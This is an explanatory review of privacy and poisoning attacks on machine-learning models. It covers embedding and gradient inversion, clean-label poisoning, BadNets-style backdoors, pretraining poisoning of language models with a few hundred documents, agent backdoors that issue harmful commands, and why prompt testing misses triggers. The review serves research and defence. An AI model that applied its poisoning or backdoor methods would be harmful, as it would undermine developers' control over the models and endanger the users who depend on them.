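An attacker can sometimes recover text from embeddings, without talking to a chatbot. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Many search systems use a model to turn each document into an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the system can find relevant documents by comparing the numbers. Chatbots that look things up in a company's files often rely on stored embeddings. These can seem safe to give to an outside supplier because the numbers look meaningless to a person.

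*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker who has a stolen embedding and can use the model that made it can often recover a short text exactly. A second model guesses the text, the attacker computes the embedding of the guess, and the second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct its guess. After repeated corrections, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer texts were harder to recover exactly, and adding a little random noise to the embeddings made the attack much less accurate while barely affecting their usefulness for search.

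The attacker in that study needed access to the embedding model. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relaxed this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* by learning to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a familiar one, without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. They used the translated embeddings to classify the documents and infer some sensitive facts about them, a weaker result than recovering the exact words.

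### Examples from training updates

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. For example, each hospital in a group keeps its patient records and calculates how the shared model's parameters should change to fit those records better. It sends only this update, called a gradient, to a central server, which combines the hospitals' updates.

Gradient inversion reconstructs training records from the model update they produced. Oualha (2025) outlines the basic method in *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence*. The attacker, who might run the server, starts with random dummy data, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the real one. The dummy data should then resemble the real records. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, used this method to recover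 images and sentences from very small batches of data. Larger batches make the search harder because one gradient mixes contributions from many examples.

Language models make part of this easier, since text consists of tokens from a fixed list. In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) exploited the fact that a layer's gradient is built from that layer's inputs. An attacker can check which tokens in the vocabulary are consistent with the gradient and then piece together the sequences. The attack recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. It requires the model's parameters as well as the gradient, but a server in federated learning normally has both.

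### Which of these are model inversion?

"Model inversion" has at least two senses besides the narrow one that Vassilev and colleagues give it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists model inversion, membership inference and training-data extraction as separate attacks within one family, in which information flows from the model back to the data. Oualha treats "model inversion" and "data reconstruction" as synonyms and includes gradient matching.

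Extraction fits the broad definition of model inversion because it recovers training data from a trained model. Gradient inversion also recovers training data, but from gradients computed during training, so it fits only a looser definition. Embedding inversion fits even less well, because the attacker recovers documents that someone put through the embedding model after training, and the model may never have trained on them.

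| Attack | What the attacker works from | What the attacker recovers | Could a prompt tester observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class or attribute reconstruction | A model's scores, labels or parameters | A typical face, or a missing fact about a person | Rarely from ordinary replies |
| Extraction through prompts | A chatbot's replies | Memorised passages | Yes, if the tester recognises them |
| Extraction with deeper access | Token probabilities, parameters or further training | Memorised passages that the chatbot may never produce | No |
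| Embedding inversion | Embeddings from a search system | The stored documents | No |
| Gradient inversion | Updates sent during training | Examples used to compute them | No |

The ISO proposal's exclusion of model inversion is therefore hardest to apply to extraction, which prompt-based red teaming can catch. A tester may also see memorised text without looking for it. Cooper and Grimmelmann use "regurgitation" for any case where a model produces a near-exact copy, whatever the user intended, and "extraction" only when the user is trying to get one.

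Some companies let customers pay to train a model further without seeing its parameters. This gives customers more access than prompting a chatbot does, but less than having the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues discuss extraction through further training in their section on prompting attacks, but note that it is not itself a direct prompting attack.

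## How does data poisoning work?

An attacker who poisons training data uses the developer's ordinary training procedure to build a chosen behaviour into the model, whereas model inversion and extraction take information out of a model that is already trained.

### One value in a hundred

An average illustrates the principle. Suppose 99 values have a mean of 10, so they add up to 990. If one contributor adds a value of 1,010, the total becomes 2,000 and the mean of the 100 values doubles to 20. The median, the middle value in sorted order, barely moves because the new value counts only as one more on the high side, no matter how large it is.

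Taking an average is a simple example of training. The mean minimizes the total squared distance from the data, while the median minimizes the total distance without squaring. Squaring gives distant values much more weight, so the same bad value can do a lot of damage or almost none, depending on how the training procedure measures error.

The comparison is imperfect because anyone who read the list would notice 1,010, whereas poisoned examples often look ordinary. Neural networks also cope well with random mistakes in their training data. But Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that this tolerance doesn't extend to mistakes an attacker has chosen carefully. They cite experiments in which poisoning 0.001% of a dataset was enough for some attacks.

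### The attacker's goal and the developer's goal

Researchers often write poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose P to maximise G(θ\*), where θ\* = the parameters θ that minimise Loss(θ; C + P)

C is the clean data and P is the poisoned data. The attacker can choose only a limited number of examples for P, and may also have to make them look normal. The developer doesn't know which examples are poisoned and looks for the parameters that best fit all the data. G measures how well the resulting model achieves the attacker's goal.

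The problem is hard because the attacker would have to train a model on each candidate P to see how well P works. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the exact problem as intractable for deep neural networks and solves an approximation instead. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks may also require white-box access to the model and its training data. Attackers can avoid the mathematics by mislabeling examples, although they may need to mislabel a large share of the data to make a whole model unreliable.

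The choice of G depends on what the attacker wants. To make a model generally worse, the attacker maximises its errors on all new inputs. To get one wrong answer, the attacker considers only the chosen input. To plant a backdoor, the attacker aims for a chosen behaviour whenever the trigger is present and normal behaviour otherwise.

### Making the whole model worse

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how much harm one poisoned training example can do. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two categories with a boundary, leaving as wide a gap as possible on either side. Biggio and his colleagues trained one on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7s and 1s.

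The researchers then added one image. They started with a picture of one digit labelled as the other and adjusted its pixels step by step to increase the errors of the retrained classifier. A 7 labelled as a 1, for example, gradually took on some of the shape of a 1. In the runs they describe in detail, the single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabelled picture did much less harm before they adjusted it.

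The attacker in Biggio and colleagues' experiment knew the learning algorithm and all the training data. They call this knowledge of the data generally unrealistic and present the result as a worst case. The training set was so small that one image made up about 1% of it.

Ordinary accuracy testing would reveal this attack, because the classifier makes many more mistakes on normal images. Vassilev and colleagues say that developers can usually detect such attacks by monitoring standard performance measures. But the developer needs clean test data and some idea of how accurate the model should be. If a system keeps retraining after release, its users may encounter the errors before the developer does.

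### One wrong answer

Other attackers want a model that works well except in one case. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit that email, but can send other emails to people at the company and hope they end up in the filter's training data.

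In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies a training example that someone else labels correctly. The example looks like an ordinary member of its category, so a person checking the labels would find nothing to correct. An attacker who controlled the labels could instead add a copy of the target with the wrong label.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that another group had trained on a large image collection. They retrained only its final layer to tell dogs from fish. The earlier layers turn each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer draws a boundary between the features of dogs and those of fish.

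In one version, the researchers chose a fish picture as the target and slightly altered a picture of a dog. It still looked like the same dog, but its features were now close to those of the fish. During training, the model's boundary between dogs and fish moved to put the altered picture on the dog side, which put the target fish there too. The fish picture was unaltered and was not in the training data.

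The researchers repeated the experiment 1,099 times, with a different target and one altered picture each time. The model misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Its overall accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and never by more than 0.4. Even if a developer's test set of 1,099 pictures included the target, that mistake would lower the score by less than 0.1 points. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) likewise concludes that overall performance cannot reveal targeted attacks of this kind.

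The attack's success rate was perfect partly because of the set-up. The attacker knew the network's parameters, and the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights but only 1,801 training examples, so the layer could fit almost any training example. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is not possible in general.

The attack was harder when they retrained every layer of a different network. Its early layers learned to process an altered picture differently, which moved the picture's features away from the target's and back among those of its own category. With about 50 altered pictures, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time. Zhu later made altered pictures that also worked on networks the attacker couldn't inspect, and *MetaPoison* reports the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch.

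### Backdoors

A clean-label attack that targets one picture works without changing that picture. With a backdoor, the attacker can use many different inputs, but each one must contain the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated backdoor attacks with handwritten digits and then with American traffic signs.

For the traffic signs, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added a picture of a small sticker to each copied sign, and changed the label from "stop sign" to "speed limit". They trained three networks this way, each with a different sticker. Each network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with its sticker as speed-limit signs. They also put a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A poisoned network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

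On ordinary signs, the three backdoored networks had average accuracies of 87.1%, 89.3% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. The test images had no stickers, so they could not activate the backdoors, and testing with more images of the same kind would not have revealed them.

In the network with the lowest average accuracy, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that the average obscured. A developer who compared its accuracy in each category with that of an honestly trained network might have noticed that something was wrong, though not what had caused it. The customer in this scenario had paid someone else to do the training and probably would not have had an honestly trained network.

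Studies of backdoors need at least two measurements. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls them attack success rate and clean performance. Clean performance is how well the model works on inputs the attacker has not touched, and it is usually the only one of the two that the developer sees.

Gu and colleagues then retrained one of the networks on clean images of Swedish signs, which weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The retrained network's accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly higher than the 72.7% of a comparable clean network. On signs with the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the clean network's fell only to 70.2%.

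The attacker in *BadNets* trained the model and could change the training settings as well as the data. Some of the digit experiments required changes to the settings. Someone who can only contribute data can still plant a backdoor. Shafahi and colleagues cite another 2017 study that did so with about 50 training examples. Researchers have since made clean-label backdoors, although Vassilev and colleagues report that these typically need more poisoned examples.

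### Who can alter the training data?

Many people contribute to a modern language model without working for its developer. They can affect different parts of the process:

| Source of material | When it enters | Who could alter it | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Pretraining | Site owners, anyone who takes over a site, and users of sites with open editing | The text or images on those pages |
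| Sample answers | Post-training | Contractors and volunteers who write them | The request and the answer the model learns to imitate |
| Ratings and user feedback | Post-training or later updates | Paid raters, or users if the developer trains on their feedback | Which answers the training rewards |
| A customer's own examples | Further training for a particular use | The customer, its staff or its data suppliers | Potentially the whole of a small dataset |
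| A model from another organisation | Before the customer's own training | The publisher, or someone who replaces the published file | The parameters, and possibly the data used to train them |

The owner of a web page controls only a tiny share of a pretraining corpus. Contractors contribute to much smaller datasets, and their examples show the model directly how to respond. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that poison sample answers so that a model gives useless responses whenever a request contains a particular phrase. They also describe attacks that poison human ratings to plant a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards.

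Services that accept files from the public can also be vulnerable to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident at VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. Like Gmail's spam filter, the service kept learning from new submissions. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples from one family of ransomware, which is software that locks people's files and demands payment. These samples caused the service to misclassify that family.

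Anyone who downloads a model also gets the effects of any poisoning in its earlier training. Gu and colleagues found in 2017 that users of a popular repository often obtained models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a different one. Developers now also share adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters that change how a larger model behaves. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists shared adapters as a separate route of attack, because the attacker only has to publish a doctored one and wait for others to use it.

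Further training can make a model behave badly even without an attack. Li and colleagues found that training on entirely harmless examples could weaken the safeguards of post-trained models.

### How exposed are web datasets?

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can alter some of the data. Carlini and colleagues examined whether this was realistic for datasets collected from the web. They studied ten large image datasets whose curators provided links instead of copies because storing the images would be too expensive or would raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images from these links, possibly years after the curator compiled the list.

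The images that a dataset links to may change before someone downloads them. Website addresses expire when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever registers an address next controls what the old links return. Carlini and colleagues calculated that someone could control at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied for less than $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but one dataset took nearly a year to compile and already had some images on expired addresses the day it was released.

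To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each one and recorded the requests without returning any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also simulated an attack on their own copy of a dataset with 400 million images. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, without changing the captions. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a separate test, they tried to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe and succeeded more than 90% of the time. So an attacker could afford to replace many more images than either attack needed.

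Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers usually train on its periodic snapshots, which can preserve a malicious edit that editors reverse soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and models for those languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

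The researchers calculated the 6.5% from past editing records and made no edits themselves. They think limits on editing and bans on abusive users would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. But an attacker would need far less than 6.5% to match the amounts used in earlier poisoning experiments.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already exploited expired addresses in two of the image datasets, and found none. The one suspicious case turned out to be an address speculator who returned advertisements in place of images. Their study shows that web datasets were cheap to alter, but gives no evidence that anyone had poisoned them.

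After the researchers contacted them, the curators of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also added an option to check these hashes to the most widely used download tool. Publishing hashes helps only if download software checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts for them never checked.

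The check also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. Requiring exact matches would discard most of the dataset, which gives developers a strong reason to leave the check off.

The response was incomplete in other ways. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the study, had no hashes. The researchers suggested that Wikipedia could delay each snapshot and include corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Staff at its parent organisation acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. General web collections are even harder to protect because they have no trusted original to compare against. A hash can only reveal changes made after a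 page was collected, so it can't detect a page that was already poisoned.

### False documents and edited parameters

A false document can mislead a chatbot without changing its parameters, as in indirect prompt injection. Some chatbots search a company's files while they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If someone puts a false refund policy into those files, the chatbot may repeat it to customers until the company deletes every copy. If the developer had trained the model on the false policy, they would have to retrain or repair the model as well as delete the document.

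Vassilev and colleagues treat control of training data and control of the documents a model reads while in use as separate attacker capabilities. Wang and Luan, by contrast, put poisoning in the same broad family as jailbreaks because both use data to influence a model. That grouping is reasonable for a survey of attacks, although a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged.

In model poisoning, the attacker edits the parameters directly, which need not leave any trace in the training data. Li and colleagues tested published methods of this kind and found that edits that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones.

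Fendley and colleagues use "model poisoning" more broadly, to include attacks that change the training procedure, for example by altering how it calculates the loss. By that definition, the attacker in *BadNets* could have carried out model poisoning, although the backdoor came from altered training images. To rule out all of these attacks, a developer would need to check the data, the training process and the finished parameters.

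## How much poisoned data is needed, and does its effect last?

Researchers used to measure the poisoning of pretraining data as a share of the corpus. If an attacker needs a fixed share, a bigger corpus protects the model because the attacker has to plant more text. Newer experiments suggest that, at least for simple behaviours, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. Researchers agree less on whether the planted behaviour survives later training.

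### One token in a thousand

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poisoned pretraining text could still affect a model after it had become a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first on sample answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

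Zhang and colleagues tried to plant four behaviours. Three were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, or comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The fourth was a general bias with no trigger, such as preferring one brand of printer or believing a false fact. All except the harmful-request backdoor had a measurable effect after post-training. Some poisoned models answered every prompt with gibberish when the trigger was present, but their output looked the same as a clean model's when it was absent. The harmful-request backdoor did not make the models less safe by the researchers' measure, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The researchers suspect that these models had too little training to learn such a complicated pattern.

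They repeated the gibberish attack with less poison and found that it still persisted at 0.001% of tokens.

Even so, 0.1% became a common reference point. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant a billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from and an attacker could alter an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia, or more than 0.25% of the corpus. Their argument depends heavily on Wikipedia's share of the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open collection.

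### 250 documents

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) increased the amount of data with model size. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

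The planted behaviour was again gibberish in response to a trigger. Souly and colleagues detected it using perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. They counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. They tested no number in between, so fewer than 250 may be enough.

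The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

For a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, the same poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the data. In the largest models they made up less than a twentieth of that share, yet the attack worked about as well. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the data, an attacker would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens for the largest models, about 620 times as many as these documents contained.

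Souly and colleagues then continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to plant a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, although it needed more of them when many fell in the same training step.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned ones they needed. When they planted the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. They fitted this formula to the results:

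success rate = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^p)

Here n is the total number of examples and p is the number of poisoned ones. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which quickly pushes the success rate towards 100%. Dataset size matters much less. According to the formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about five. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

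The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on how the developer trains the model. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 to 90 poisoned ones to pass 80%, depending on how much each training step changed its parameters.

### Why extra clean data offers little protection

Clean documents do little to dilute a backdoor because they hardly ever contain the trigger. They teach the model how to continue ordinary text but almost nothing about what should follow the trigger, so they don't contradict the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

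In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyzed a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. They calculated how strong a trigger has to be, meaning how far it shifts the input, as the poisoned share π gets smaller. If the neuron can only weigh features fixed in advance, the required strength grows in proportion to 1/π^(1/2). If it can learn a new feature from the data, it learns one that detects the trigger, and the required strength grows only in proportion to 1/π^(1/4). Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger ten times stronger in the first case and about three times stronger in the second. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs barely changes.

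This helps explain why a small share of poisoned data can be enough, but it doesn't prove that a constant number of documents will always be enough. The required strength still rises as the share falls, so the theory predicts that dilution weakens the attack, though slowly. A language model is also far more complicated than the single neuron in the theory.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested the idea on a model with 4 billion parameters that could use software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and tried to make the model take an extra, unauthorised action. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data. But no attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up about half of the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed only 50 to 90 to switch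 languages, so the number needed varies widely between behaviours and training set-ups.

Chance also played a large part near the threshold. In one group of four runs with the same mixture of data, the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, but the training loss was almost identical, so a developer could not have used it to tell how well the attack had worked.

When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, most of the successfully poisoned models also misbehaved on more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Ordinary testing is more likely to catch a backdoor like that.

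### What later training removes

A model poisoned during pretraining goes through more training before it reaches users. Souly and colleagues found that continuing to train Pythia on clean text slowly weakened its backdoor. The backdoor weakened at different rates for three ways of mixing in the poison, but they had too few results to say why. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones. After about 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate had fallen almost to zero.

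They also simulated safety training on the models that switched to German by teaching them to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's effect but didn't eliminate it. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. The test favoured the defender because the clean examples taught nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples so precisely.

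Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, so their 250-document result describes models straight after pretraining, not finished chatbots.

Other researchers have found that clean post-training can suppress a backdoor planted earlier. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned sample answers used to fine-tune models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. About 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 were enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then brought that rate close to zero in every model.

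However, the backdoor returned when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, in some cases with an amount that had little effect by itself. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. A company that checks each dataset separately could underestimate the effect of poisoned data in both.

Graf and colleagues found that a planted bias also faded, and that larger models kept less of it. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one company over a competitor. A poison rate of 0.1% raised the favoured company's score by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found a consistent bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion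 parameters. The two studies used different corpora, poisoned text and post-training data, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study, backdoors that researchers added by fine-tuning survived safety training, and did so more reliably in larger models. These results don't establish whether post-training generally removes the effects of poisoning.

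### Backdoors that survive in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the step that Souly and colleagues had left open. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer by issuing commands. The post-training included sample answers, preference training and a final stage that rewarded the agents for completing tasks correctly. The planted behaviour was issuing a harmful command chosen by the attacker.

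One class of trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, and the other was unusual text that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table gives the results after all stages of training, with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned.

| Model size | Ordinary text: any success in 32 attempts | Ordinary text: single attempt | Unusual text: any success in 32 attempts | Unusual text: single attempt |
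|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figures of 92.7% and 10.5% count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues justify this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The lower figures are more relevant to the risk in a single use.

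The two ways of counting also reveal how the successes were spread. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 = 44%

The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts, and most of the others produced none when repeated 32 times.

The averages combine training runs with very different results. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. How the researchers wrote the poisoned documents mattered even more. The table reports the better of two approaches. With the other, the largest model reached only 3.2% with the ordinary-text trigger and 0.0% with the unusual-text trigger.

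The poisoned models looked normal on clean tests. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they never issued the harmful command on a separate test of ordinary computer tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the attack prompts without the unusual-text trigger.

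### Does the figure of 250 apply more widely?

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, 0.1% of the corpus was roughly 500,000 documents, about 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five training runs covering all three model sizes, and the success rate after post-training was 0.0% in all five.

Somewhat larger amounts had small effects. With 2,500 documents and the unusual-text trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and on 0.07% of individual attempts. With 50,000 documents, it issued the command at least once on 0.8% of prompts. More poison should not weaken an attack, and Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, since they trained only one model at each level.

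Another pair of runs does not fit the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 of them, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent reached 20.8%, while the larger agent reached 0.8%. The larger model had trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, so dilution could explain some of the gap. But these too were single runs, and repeated runs of the main experiment varied widely.

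Souly and colleagues showed only for a few simple behaviours that the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples and not on their rate. Reviews can make this evidence sound more general than it is, as the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) does when it cites their 250-document result.

Fendley and colleagues distinguish an attack's efficiency (how much it achieves for the amount of data poisoned) from its persistence (how well the effect survives later training and other changes). Souly and colleagues, who mainly measured efficiency, show that a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour during pretraining. Hu and colleagues, who mainly measured persistence, show that a more dangerous behaviour can survive full post-training when the attacker plants far more documents. Neither study shows that 250 documents can put a lasting, dangerous backdoor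 into a finished product.

Both studies also used small models. The NIST taxonomy gives an example of a model with 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, about 40 times as many of each as the largest model Souly and colleagues trained. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough at that scale, they would make up about 0.000004% of the training data, but this extrapolates beyond the models tested.

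Hu and colleagues expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because attack success rose with model size in their main experiment. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend for a planted bias. Many developers also add a training stage focused on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poisoning is unknown.

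Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers test directly how much poisoned data is needed for a lasting effect. Developers could plant harmless backdoors as canaries in their large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain at the end.

### Outside the laboratory

The research described here on poisoning language model pretraining mostly concerns what an attacker could do. The real incidents at Gmail and VirusTotal did not involve language model pretraining.

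Graf and colleagues ran a simulation on stored web pages to estimate how often text planted in public comments would end up in a training corpus. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed. At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus.

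That calculation combines planted comments averaging fewer than 40 words with results from the 250-document experiment, whose documents were much longer, averaging 1,680 tokens. Real sites may also block automated comments, and other developers filter their data differently. Some have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies but removed the gibberish poison, for which there is the best evidence that a small, constant number of documents is enough.

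Some people poison data to protect their own work. Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to alter their images before posting them, so that an image generator trained on copies learns false associations. The fact that artists use the tool doesn't show that it has changed a commercial model. That would require evidence that altered images reached the training data, survived any filtering and caused errors that a comparable model trained without them doesn't make. Results for image generators are also a poor guide to how many documents it would take to poison a language model.

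The dispute over the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian news, is about whether chatbots learned the network's claims in training or found its pages through web search. An attack through retrieved documents can work with very little material. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports an experiment in which one such attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question.

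Researchers could test the training explanation by turning off web search and comparing the chatbot with a similar model trained without the network's pages. Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial models because companies seldom publish their training data. Finding the pages in a training corpus would not be enough to confirm the explanation, because a model can train on a claim and show little sign of it after post-training. This happened with the largest models in Graf and colleagues' experiment.

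## Why can testing with prompts not rule these attacks out?

A prompt test shows how a finished system responded to the inputs that someone tried. If one of those inputs brings out a stranger's medical record or an unauthorised command, the tester has found a real problem. Finding no such output is only weak evidence that the system is safe, because a backdoor may need an input that nobody tried, and a model may retain training data that it did not output during the test.

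### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from the requests a chatbot normally receives, and the chatbot handles all of them properly. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is:

(1 − p)^n

By convention, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

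(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails on fewer than about three requests in 10,000. A service that handles a billion requests could still fail on up to about 300,000 of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to close this gap between small tests and large-scale use. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, they estimated the probability that each test query would produce the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolated from the highest probabilities, and could predict failures across up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

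Both the 0.03% bound and the forecast rely on the assumption that inputs in use resemble test inputs, and a backdoor breaks that assumption. If the trigger appears in one normal request in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including it. If it never appears in normal requests, more tests of the same kind won't help. The attacker can still send the trigger as often as they like, and the backdoor can work every time even while the chatbot's failure rate on ordinary requests stays well below 0.03%.

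The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained behaved much like this, since they never issued the planted command on ordinary computer tasks.

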